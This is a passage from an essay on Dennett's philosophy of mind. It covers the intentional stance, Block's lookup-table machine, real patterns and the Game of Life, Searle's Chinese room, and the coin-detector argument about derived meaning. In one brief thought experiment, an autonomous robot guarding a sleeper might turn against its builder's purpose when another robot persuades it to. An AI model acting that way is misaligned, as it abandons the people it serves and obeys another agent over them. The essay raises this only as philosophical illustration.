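Nobody could now use this device to control the speed of a train. Its information about Winnipeg and the price of fuel would be useless, and its eye would detect the wrong things. Each improvement leaves fewer other settings in which the device would still work and all its states would make sense together. Eventually, the only interpretation left for practical purposes is that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett allowed that another interpretation is always possible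 in principle. He borrowed a comparison from John McCarthy, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated ways of deciphering it are to both produce sense.

The improvements also require much more machinery. An eye that can detect more than shivering needs a complicated visual system. The state we call the belief that the room is cold can now arise from the heat sensor, a complaint or an inference about Winnipeg, and it can lead the device to light the boiler, order fuel or inspect a window. If we move the device to a hot country, it will sense the difference and its internal states will change, whereas an ordinary thermostat can't detect that it has begun to control a train.

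For Dennett, we can speak of representations inside a system only after finding that the intentional stance works on it. We then look for internal states that guide its behaviour and interpret them as representing the world. He saw no "magic moment" between the simplest thermostat and a human being at which this interpretation becomes correct. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for the chemical composition of what its inhabitants call water. Someone from Earth who woke up there would not notice the difference. Dennett thought that person was in the same position as a thermostat moved from a boiler to a water tank. But almost anything can replace the boiler, whereas a planet would have to match ours down to the scuff marks on a neighbour's shoes to go unnoticed.

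In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) described Cog, an attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build a robot with connections of this kind. Cog had human-sized eyes, arms and hands, and sensors for touch and a sort of pain. Its designers planned a long "infancy" in which it would learn to coordinate hand and eye, keep track of objects and protect itself from damage. Dennett thought that if Cog learned to find thorns in its fingers and pull them out, it would be hard to persuade its builders that it still lacked some indefinable extra.

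Many people will still resist the idea that a plain thermostat has even the poorest kind of belief. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed excluding it by speaking of beliefs and desires only when doing so groups events that otherwise have nothing in common. The many ways to order 500 shares pass this test. A thermostat fails it, because the same simple physical process occurs every time it switches off the boiler. Bennett remarked that nobody had explained the idea better than Dennett, who had not made it a requirement. Dennett could adopt it without giving up much, since the improved thermostat would pass.

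### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

The rule about rationality drew the most persistent criticism. Stich describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. By Dennett's method, we would first look for an unexpected belief or desire, and wonder whether the boy is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Stich says anyone would actually think first that the boy is not yet very good at sums.

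Stich makes the same point with an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly. The astronaut can see an asteroid through the window and knows that it exerts a gravitational pull, but he forgets to allow for it. This explains his mistake clearly, and we need such explanations to decide whom to blame. An ideally rational agent would have drawn the conclusion, so Stich argues that a theory about ideally rational agents has no room for the astronaut's mistake. Such a theory can't easily describe odd desires either. A man who dislikes hot weather may spend his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection, though it is hard to see why anyone *ought* to want a spider.

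Stich thinks that we measure other people against ourselves. In his example, a safety engineer called Oscar fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have known of the implication until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. A perfectly rational agent would have seen the danger, but we excuse Oscar because we can imagine making his mistake. His colleague Otto only had to memorise the rule that he must order everyone out when a red light flashes. If Otto says that he remembered the rule and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to give the order, we suspect that he is hiding something, because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

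Stich argues that natural selection cannot be relied on to close the gap by making real creatures nearly rational, because it favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything that looks similar may acquire many false beliefs about poison and live longer because of them. Stich (1985) also defended the psychologists who study errors in reasoning against philosophers who claimed that no experiment could show that people are irrational.

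Dennett's comparison with chess players who make illegal moves partly fits the boy. We can call his answer a mistake in arithmetic only because we assume he knows the price and wants to give the right change. But we expect the mistake because of our experience with children, and Dennett concedes, in a later passage that Stich quotes, that we use such experience to correct our predictions.

For more serious failures, such as self-deception, Dennett said there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes, just as nobody can draw the correct wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. This is plausible for someone who half admits an unpleasant truth and half denies it, but not for the boy, since we have no doubt about what he thinks a quarter is worth. But Stich's own account has trouble with chess engines. A beginner expects a strong engine to find moves he would miss, so he can't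 be predicting its moves from its likeness to him.

### A machine with every answer written down

Ned Block thought that no test of behaviour, however demanding, could be enough. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in that time in which at least one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha might have said.

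The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It will give a sensible answer to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whom we might call a genius until we learned how he did it.

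Block was willing to call Martians intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is not intelligent. If he is right, Dennett's definition has a problem, because anyone could predict the machine's answers by asking what Aunt Bertha would believe and want.

The obvious difficulty is the size of the list. Block supposed, admittedly without much basis, that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

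Dennett had responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, he proposed that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the task gets longer. On Block's figures, each additional sentence makes the list 10^15 times longer. Dennett raises the same consideration in *True Believers*. Adding a tenth more words or inputs to a system tends to make it many times more complicated, yet a brain of limited size keeps learning new words and theories. Dennett inferred that the brain must represent things in some economical way that it can extend indefinitely. He thought it likely, though far from certain, that this would resemble a language.

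Block answered that Dennett had conceded his point by making intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He also doubted that Dennett's proposal would work, because human brains may themselves use methods that would need impossible resources if a conversation went on long enough. A strict version of the proposal would then count us as unintelligent. A looser version, which required only that the resources last through the test, might count some reduced form of Block's machine as intelligent.

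Block's point about the definition seems right. In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer, and also that this puts "a severe constraint" on what a believer is like inside. The constraint holds for anything small enough to fit in our universe. If Block's table could exist, it would meet the definition but not the constraint, so Dennett must either add a condition about the inside or accept the table as a believer. Such cases did not much trouble him, and in a passage quoted in *GAZP vs. GLUT* he calls the table a "fantasy".

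McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table would be as stupid as Block thought. Programmers often replace a calculation with a table to save time. A program that multiplies numbers up to 100, for example, can look up the answers in a list of 10,000 products. If scientists ever write a program that works as a human mind does, a computer could in principle turn it into Block's table without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we should grant them to the table as well. He thinks we miss this because we look at the simple search procedure and ignore the enormous table.

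But looking up a product in a table isn't multiplication. The multiplication took place when somebody made the table, and one could say the same of Aunt Bertha's thinking. Block had also considered a machine whose list arose by cosmic accident, so no mind or program had ever worked out the replies. He judged it just as unintelligent, and McDermott's argument doesn't apply to it.

A judge who has an hour of sensible conversation with a real machine can rule out Block's full table, because it would be too large to build. It is harder to rule out the smaller machine Block suggested as a substitute, which would combine a limited number of stored conversations with tricks for changing the subject. That machine would not reply sensibly to everything, but Block pointed out that most people wouldn't either after an hour of the judge's questions.

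## A noisy picture, the Game of Life and whether beliefs are real

Dennett thought that the Martians who predict Wall Street from its particles miss a real pattern, but he had not yet said what makes a pattern real. Critics kept asking whether beliefs exist or are only a convenient way of talking. Dennett had compared beliefs with centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are real.

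Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered that anyone can define abstract points as exact as a centre of gravity. One of his examples was the centre of the smallest sphere that could hold all the socks he had ever lost. This point exists in the same sense as a centre of gravity, but it is useless, whereas centres of gravity help us describe real forces. He thought we call some abstract objects real because they are useful in this way. To argue that beliefs are real too, he began with a pattern simple enough to measure.

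### Six frames of dots

Dennett wrote a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so five black squares appear side by side. He called this pattern *bar code*. He printed six frames, labelled A to F, and let random noise spoil some of the dots. In frame D the squares are almost perfect. In frames A and C, which have 25% noise, they are speckled but still visible. Frame F looks like pure noise, although the same program produced it.

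Dennett denied that bar code is present but hidden in frame F, because he thought a pattern must be something that an observer could in principle recognise. To make this exact, he asked how many bits (yes-or-no answers) it would take to send a frame. Listing every dot as black or white always works and takes 900 bits. Frame D takes far fewer if it is described as bar code except at dots 57, 88 and a few others. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

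Dennett did not calculate how much each description saves, but a standard formula from information theory gives an estimate. Suppose that the noise flips a share p of the dots from black to white or from white to black. With an efficient code, naming the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p).

H(p) is the average number of bits per dot needed to say whether the dot is an exception. Specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1% noise and 730 bits at 25%. At 50% it takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, and the sender must still describe the bar code itself, so the pattern is gone.

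These figures depend on an efficient code. A simpler method is to number the dots and list the numbers of the exceptions, at ten bits each. This works well at 1% noise, where nine exceptions take 90 bits. But at 25% noise, the list of about 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits. Someone who tried only this method would conclude that frame A has no pattern, although anyone can see the squares. So it matters that Dennett's criterion requires only that a shorter description exist, not that anybody has found it.

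Our eyes find some patterns much more easily than others. If we rewrote frame B as a string of letters and digits, we would probably see no pattern in it, though the information would be the same. Knowledge also helps us recognize patterns. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when somebody places the same pieces at random.

We also don't always want an exact copy. If we care only that a frame is bar code with 25% noise, then A and C show the same pattern, even though they differ dot by dot. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts that he will often lose. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but takes longer over each prediction. He tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones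 replies that he is getting just as rich, because he can place more bets. Dennett thought both patterns were real, and that the choice between them depends on how serious the errors are and how much work the calculation takes. Scientists make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's would be more accurate.

### Gliders and a galaxy that plays chess

For an example closer to people, Dennett turned to mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. At every tick, all the cells change together according to one rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off.

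A *glider* can start as a row of three cells, with a fourth directly above the right-hand end and a fifth diagonally above the fourth, to its left. At the first tick, the left end of the row and the top cell turn off, because each has only one neighbour that is on. Two other cells turn on, one above the left end of the row and one below its middle, because each has three. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. After eight, it contains none of the cells it started with. Martin Gardner, who made the game famous, explains in *The Game of Life, Part I* that Conway called one cell per tick the "speed of light", because nothing on the grid can travel faster. A glider travels at a quarter of that speed.

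Cells on the grid only turn on and off in place, so strictly speaking nothing moves. But someone who thinks of the glider as a moving object can predict that in 400 ticks it will be a hundred cells further along the diagonal, without calculating the ticks in between. The prediction will fail if the glider hits something on the way. For example, a shape called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Calculating every cell is slow, but it never gives a wrong answer, because the rule has no exceptions.

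Describing the Game of Life in terms of gliders mainly saves time. Gardner describes a five-cell shape, the R pentomino, that takes 1,103 ticks to settle down and sends out six gliders before it does. The starting position and the rule together give a complete and very short description of this history. A description in terms of gliders takes many fewer bits than a list of every cell at every tick, but no fewer than the starting position and the rule. It does save the work of applying the rule over and over. Dennett valued this saving highly, but his criterion does not measure it because it counts only bits.

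Gliders and eaters can serve as parts of larger machines. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a universal Turing machine from them, which can carry out any computation. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a version able to reproduce itself would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and from far enough away to see all of it, the machine would look like a hazy galaxy.

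Dennett supposed that such a machine was playing chess against itself. Someone who did not know this would learn almost nothing from watching the dots. An observer who worked out which streams of gliders stood for which symbols could ignore the cells and predict the machine from its program. If he also worked out which symbols stood for chess moves, he could take the intentional stance and predict its next move by looking for the best one. This would save him from calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. He would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. Dennett thought the intentional stance saves us just as much work with people, such as Mrs Gardner and her dinner guest.

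### Two accounts of what Ella believes

Dennett, who called his view *mild realism*, held that beliefs are objective patterns in behaviour that we can see only from the intentional stance, and that they need not be separate items in the head. This view has a strange consequence when two people find different patterns in the same person.

Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, but their predictions sometimes differ. Brown's account predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones's does not. If she does kill herself, Brown seems to have understood her better. Dennett replied that Jones may treat this failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak. If each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither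 can find a pattern in his errors that would improve his account, their records give no reason to prefer either account.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have expected Ella's brain to settle the matter. He thought that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought, so wherever the two accounts conflict, at most one could be right. For him, behaviour was like frame A, in which a clean process produces the pattern and noise then obscures it. Dennett answered with a second set of frames, in which he scattered black dots thickly around five positions to form bars with blurred edges. His program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above the other, and gave all three the majority colour. The bars became sharper, although the program did not specify where their edges should be. Ella's beliefs may likewise get their sharp edges from the words people use to report them,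 like the customer's wish for an exact number of baked beans. This removes the argument that only sentences in the brain could explain such a clear pattern, though it does not refute Fodor.

Donald Davidson thought that rival accounts of a mind can be like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees on one and 0 on the other, and both are correct. On this view, Brown and Jones are both right because they describe the same facts in different terms. But switching scales never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live. Dennett therefore held that there could be two real patterns in her behaviour, and no deeper fact about which one gives the beliefs she really has. He admitted that this made him less of a realist than Davidson.

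Richard Rorty, as Dennett understood him, held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. On that view, neither account of Ella describes anything in her, and folk psychology might succeed only in the opinion of the people who use it. Dennett returned to his comparison with astrology, whose believers also encourage one another. Nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology's patterns, he wrote, "only by selling the patterns to others". If Brown and Jones can both win money from strangers by betting on what Ella will do, they have learned something about her.

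Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace both accounts with a much better one. He admired the predictive power of folk psychology as much as Dennett did, so they disagreed about the future. Dennett accepted that a description of Ella's nerve cells would predict some of what Brown and Jones call noise, but he doubted that it would be convenient enough for anyone to give up talking about beliefs. He offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet on it.

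The suicide is still a hard case for Dennett. He conceded that a close look at Ella's last seconds would favour Brown, but said that anyone who looked so closely would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He also allowed that some accounts are wrong, and that Jones should give up his if it requires him to claim that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

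A mathematical result further limits when the two accounts can be equally good. In a note in The Bactra Review, Cosma Shalizi points out that Dennett considers only one series of data. For a source that produces many series with the same statistics, Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that there is essentially one smallest model that predicts as well as the data allow. So if Brown and Jones would give different odds in the same situation, at least one of them is not using the best model. Dennett could reply that Ella has only one life, and that the best model of her might be too large for anyone to use and might not mention beliefs at all. But then Brown and Jones would be tied partly because they can observe and calculate so little, and not only because of what Ella is like.

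### Whether a shorter description is enough

Dennett's criterion is easy to meet. Suppose we scatter 900 dots at random but make 60% of them black. By the same formula, an efficient code needs about 874 bits for this frame, fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. The frame therefore contains a real pattern, though only the trivial one that most of its dots are black.

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that the criterion cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones, because any data set equals any pattern we choose plus the corrections needed to get from that pattern to the data. Oceanographers divide up sea-level measurements this way. The sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific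 end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of tides, currents, winds and other causes. A scientist who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

McAllister also imagines a cause that leaves the same trace in two experiments. In the second, other causes add so much noise that a pattern no cause produced gives a shorter description of the data than the trace does. He concludes that compression is a poor guide to what exists, and that we should count every pattern as real. His chapter appeared in a volume about Dennett's paper. Tyler Millhouse, one of the editors, told the University of Arizona College of Information Science that Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter (*Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026), but Dennett died before the book was finished.

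Dennett could have based much of a reply to McAllister on frame F. The bar-code program produced that frame, but noise hides every trace of the program, and Dennett accepted that the pattern is not there. He was asking which patterns the data contain, whereas McAllister asks which causes produced the data. Most of the arbitrary patterns that McAllister allows would also fail Dennett's test, because listing their errors takes as many bits as the patterns save. But McAllister is right that far more patterns pass the test than anyone would want to call real.

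One remedy is to require that a pattern also be useful for prediction, as the story of the two gamblers suggests. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace 2024) makes the reality of a pattern depend on how well theories that include it explain and predict. James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter rule in 2007, which excludes a pattern if another pattern of less "logical depth" yields the same predictions. Logical depth is roughly the computing time needed to get from a short description back to the data, so their rule takes account of the kind of computation that describing the Game of Life in terms of gliders saves. McAllister objects that the rule would allow only one real pattern in any set of data. That would rule out either Brown's account of Ella or Jones's, even if both were winning their bets.

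Another worry is that the length of a description depends on the language. Two friends could agree that the letter F stands for frame F, and then one could send the other the frame as a single letter. Dennett answered that a naming system must be able to describe every possible frame, so most names would have to be about as long as the frames themselves. Mathematicians have also proved that switching from one general programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This amount could exceed the length saved on a frame of 900 dots, but it would hardly matter for a record of everything a person did in a year.

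A more serious problem is that no program can find the shortest description of every set of data. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, therefore recommends comparing particular descriptions by adding the length of each to the number of bits needed to correct its errors. His example is the string 0110111001101110, and for simplicity he counts one bit for each wrong digit and nothing for the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits plus 10 for errors, or 12. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits plus 2 for errors, or 10. Writing out the string takes 16, so the second description is the best of the three. But repeating 01101110 twice gives the string without errors and takes only 8 bits. Gładziejewski doesn't list this description, but the pattern it describes still exists. Although a short description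 proves that there is a pattern, we can conclude very little from failing to find one.

Millhouse raises a different problem in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett treated a high-level model as a compressed version of a detailed record, but Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice undermines this comparison. The comparison fits beliefs poorly. We can recover frame D exactly from a list of its exceptions, but knowing that Ella wants to telephone her sister doesn't let us work out the movements of her fingers.

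According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse proposes that the more complicated an interpretation we need to find a pattern in a physical system, the less real the pattern is. The institute illustrates the danger of seeing patterns that are not there with a brain scan of a dead salmon, which scientists used to warn their colleagues. With enough freedom, we could interpret the molecules of a lectern as playing chess by making a list that matches their states to moves, but the list would have to grow with every move and would contain the whole game. To interpret the chess-playing galaxy, we need only a fixed set of rules about gliders and symbols, and the same rules still work on the next move. The fact that they keep working is a better reason for calling the galaxy's chess real than the number of bits it saves.

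### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Some readers of a draft thought Dennett had reduced beliefs to by-products with no effects. He replied with the example of a restaurant that puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign will attract a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing the colour or the lettering will make less difference than changing what the sign means to the people who see it. We can test this by experiment, and the best way to predict the results is to work out what passers-by will come to believe. Dennett held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power.

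A critic could reply that light from the sign and signals in people's nerves move each customer through the door, so beliefs play no causal role. This is a good objection to the view that beliefs are an extra force moving the body alongside the nerves. But Dennett claimed only that what people believe makes a difference to what they do, and the experiment with the sign supports that.

His other example, the Game of Life, supports it less well. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that gliders do not really cause anything, because the cells do not really interact. The computer that runs the game changes them. This is easiest to see in the version that Gardner recommends to people without a computer, which is played with counters on a board. A glider crosses the board only because somebody keeps picking up counters and putting down new ones. The nerve cells in Ella's brain, by contrast,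 act on one another without outside help.

Ladyman adds that scientists accept an object as real when several independent kinds of evidence point to it. Physicists became convinced that atoms exist when different experiments gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. The only evidence for gliders is the cells of the grid. The evidence for beliefs is more varied, since what someone says, where they look and how they bet can all point to the same belief, though all of these are still behaviour.

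Wallace compares beliefs with fluids. Describing every atom in a small box of water would take about 6 × 10^24 numbers for positions and velocities. Physicists instead describe the water as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place. There is no continuous fluid at the atomic scale, but nobody concludes that water is a fiction. Atoms are themselves patterns in something more basic, so Wallace argues that anyone who says beliefs don't exist because they are only patterns should say the same of atoms.

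The comparison answers the objection that a pattern cannot be real, but physicists know much more about fluids than anyone knows about beliefs. They can derive the equations for a fluid from the behaviour of its atoms, and have often calculated properties such as how easily it flows. Nobody can yet use the behaviour of Ella's nerve cells to derive what she will do when she wants something. Wallace says that we had better be able to understand the mechanisms that make the intentional stance work. Dennett described the explanation still owed as a loan of intelligence.

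## A vending machine and where meaning comes from

The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon only because people who have heard of him use such marks to write about him. Dennett and Haugeland report that many philosophers think books, maps and pictures likewise get their meaning from the people who make and use them. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness *derived intentionality*. On this view, thoughts have *original intentionality*, which does not come from anything else.

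This view leads to an objection to Dennett that doesn't depend on how well the intentional stance predicts. Suppose we copy an encyclopedia into a computer and add a program that answers typed questions. The computer is still a reference work that we use for our own ends, though a naive user may feel that he is talking to somebody. A chess computer looks more independent, since it tries to beat us and hides its plans. But we gave it the aim of winning, so perhaps its states are about knights and rooks only in the way a printed chess diagram is. Dennett found this reasoning persuasive but "not really an argument", and John Searle supplied one.

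### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program can answer that he didn't because it has general information about restaurants.

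Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and some questions. He doesn't know what they call them, and the characters are only squiggles to him. He also has rules in English that tell him which characters to pass out in response to which others, and he can follow them by looking only at the characters' shapes. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

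Searle argued that if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks in the room. A program only specifies what to do with symbols according to their form, so no program is enough by itself for understanding.

Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that nothing in him would. This doesn't follow, because a part can do things that the whole doesn't. A bacterium in the man's gut may be splitting in two although he is not. But Searle was right that his critics had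 not shown that the system understands, because they relied on its good answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough.

Other critics wanted to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he called himself a homunculus who doesn't know what is going on. A homunculus should be ignorant in this way under the method Dennett described in *Brainstorms*, so the ignorance of one part can't show that the whole robot understands nothing.

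Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He also allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry. But he thought understanding depends on a brain's causal powers, which a program can't supply even if it copies the firing of every nerve cell. A man could carry out such a program by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and Searle found it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese.

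People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle argued that because our tools are extensions of our purposes, we naturally talk as if they had purposes too. He later called this *as-if* intentionality, in contrast to the *intrinsic* intentionality of a person who understands English. He put the computer in the same category as the door, because any intentionality it seems to have is "solely in the minds" of its programmers and users.

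### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett replied with a machine simple enough that everyone could agree about where its meaning comes from. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters (25-cent coins) and rejects other objects. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state that Dennett calls Q, which we can read as "this is a US quarter". It sometimes makes mistakes, entering state Q for some worthless metal discs, called slugs, and rejecting some good quarters.

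A slug puts the detector into state Q by the same physical laws as a quarter does, so nothing in the mechanism makes one response right and the other wrong. We can call the device a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its builders and owners want quarters.

Suppose somebody installs the detector in Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter. The two coins look different, but a standard vending machine can't tell them apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa would be a mistake in America but is correct in Panama, where accepting a US quarter is the mistake.

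Dennett argued that what the detector's state means when it accepts its first Panamanian coin depends on how the detector got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct identification, because detecting them is now its function. If it came to Panama by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing. People may soon notice that the detector is useful and start using it to detect quarter-balboas, and from then on its state means the local coin.

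Nothing inside the detector could determine what accepting a coin means. A device made to order for Panama might be identical to it in every part. Dennett also imagined adding a simple memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years in America and isn't reset before the journey. But the counter shows only how many coins the detector has accepted, not what accepting them meant. If the detector's owners change their plans gradually, there may be no exact moment when the meaning changes.

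Dennett's opponents could accept all this about a vending machine, but they disagreed when he applied the same rules to people. In one of his examples, a man called Jones is taken to a version of Twin Earth that has schmorses instead of horses. Only a biologist with special equipment can tell the two animals apart. Jones sees a schmorse and calls it a "horse". A believer in original intentionality holds that Jones must either wrongly believe that he sees a horse or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thought there might be no fact about which of the two Jones believes.

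The coin detector's state acquired a new meaning even after ten years of use with quarters. So the fact that Jones has spent his life among horses and has never met a schmorse does not show that he is simply wrong, though many readers will want to say it does.

Another of Dennett's examples is easier to accept. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. Visitors show them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and they call that glug too. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of this general kind. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Once somebody teaches them the difference, they will have to choose. Dennett thought that until then there is no fact about which they mean, and it is hard to see what could make one meaning the right one.

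### A robot built to protect a sleeper

A person is far more complicated than a coin detector, so the comparison may seem unfair. Dennett therefore described a machine much more like us. In his thought experiment, you want to see the 25th century, and the only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to put a motorway there. The safer plan is to build a giant robot around the capsule that can look for energy and escape from danger. Dennett pointed out that plants and animals differ in much the same way.

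Since you will be asleep, the robot must make its own plans. If other people have sent robots into the future too, yours will have to compete with them for energy or ally with them. It must learn from its errors and keep track of its own internal states, and it will probably be able to talk about them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to reach. It could also turn against your purposes, since another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you for some other mission.

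Anyone who believes that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot does not really plan or decide anything, and that its states have meaning only because you built it to protect you. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described all animals, including people, as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't notice danger or look for food, but they have lasted because they helped build bodies that can. We may pursue aims that do nothing for our genes, much as the robot may abandon its sleeper. Dennett concluded that if the robot's intentionality is derived, then ours is too, and that it comes from natural selection.

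An opponent can avoid this conclusion by granting that the robot has original intentionality, but then he has to admit that an artefact can have it.

Dennett also compared a shopping list on paper with one that a shopper remembers. Everyone agrees that the ink marks have only derived intentionality. He thought the same is true of whatever stores the list in the shopper's brain, because both lists get their meaning from their role in the shopper's larger purposes.

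The obvious objection is that natural selection, unlike a robot's designer, has no intentions to pass on. Dennett agreed that it has no foresight and represents nothing, but replied that it can still favour a feature for one reason and not another. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they made noise. There was a reason for having hearts long before any creature could think of it. Dennett said that if anything has original intentionality, it is this process.

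Dennett's use of the word "derived" is strained here, because a builder can explain what his robot is for and natural selection cannot. An opponent could say that meaning first appeared in animals, so the meaning of our thoughts is original. Dennett could concede the word "original" without losing much, because he was attacking the view that a thought has an exact meaning regardless of what it is for. Natural selection represents nothing, so it cannot have specified such a meaning. Dennett therefore held that when two accounts of what a state is for are equally good, nothing further could decide what the state means. He also inferred that thinkers have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, since the detector's state changed its meaning without any change inside the detector.

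In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls that philosophers dismissed the comparison with survival machines as too radical. This surprised him because nobody disputes the biology, and their reaction was one reason he wrote *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. But someone can accept the biology and still deny that the history of our brains determines what our thoughts mean.

### Four replies

Searle denied this. He agreed with Dennett about the coin detector, but he held that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, whatever the brain's history. He granted that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but said we would stop as soon as we learned that it was running a program. He therefore rejected the inference from the robot to us. Natural selection may explain how our brains got the right powers, but on his view our thoughts don't get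 their meaning from it. But Searle never specified these powers, so we can't check whether the robot has them.

Jerry Fodor rejected the idea that meaning depends on what something is for. He said that Searle was right about artefacts, but he tried to explain error in human thoughts without what he called "Pop-Darwinian apparatus". Suppose he sees a cow in poor light, takes it for a horse and says "horse". He would not have said this unless the word was already connected with horses. But horses would make him say "horse" even if no cow ever did. Fodor proposed that the word means the thing its other causes depend on in this way.

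Dennett asked how Fodor could tell that his word "horse" means *horse* and not *horse or some other animal that looks like one*. If it means the latter, using it for a cow that looks like a horse is not an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to the meaning can remove any error. Dennett thought Fodor could solve it only by claiming to know through introspection what he means, or by asking what the word is for.

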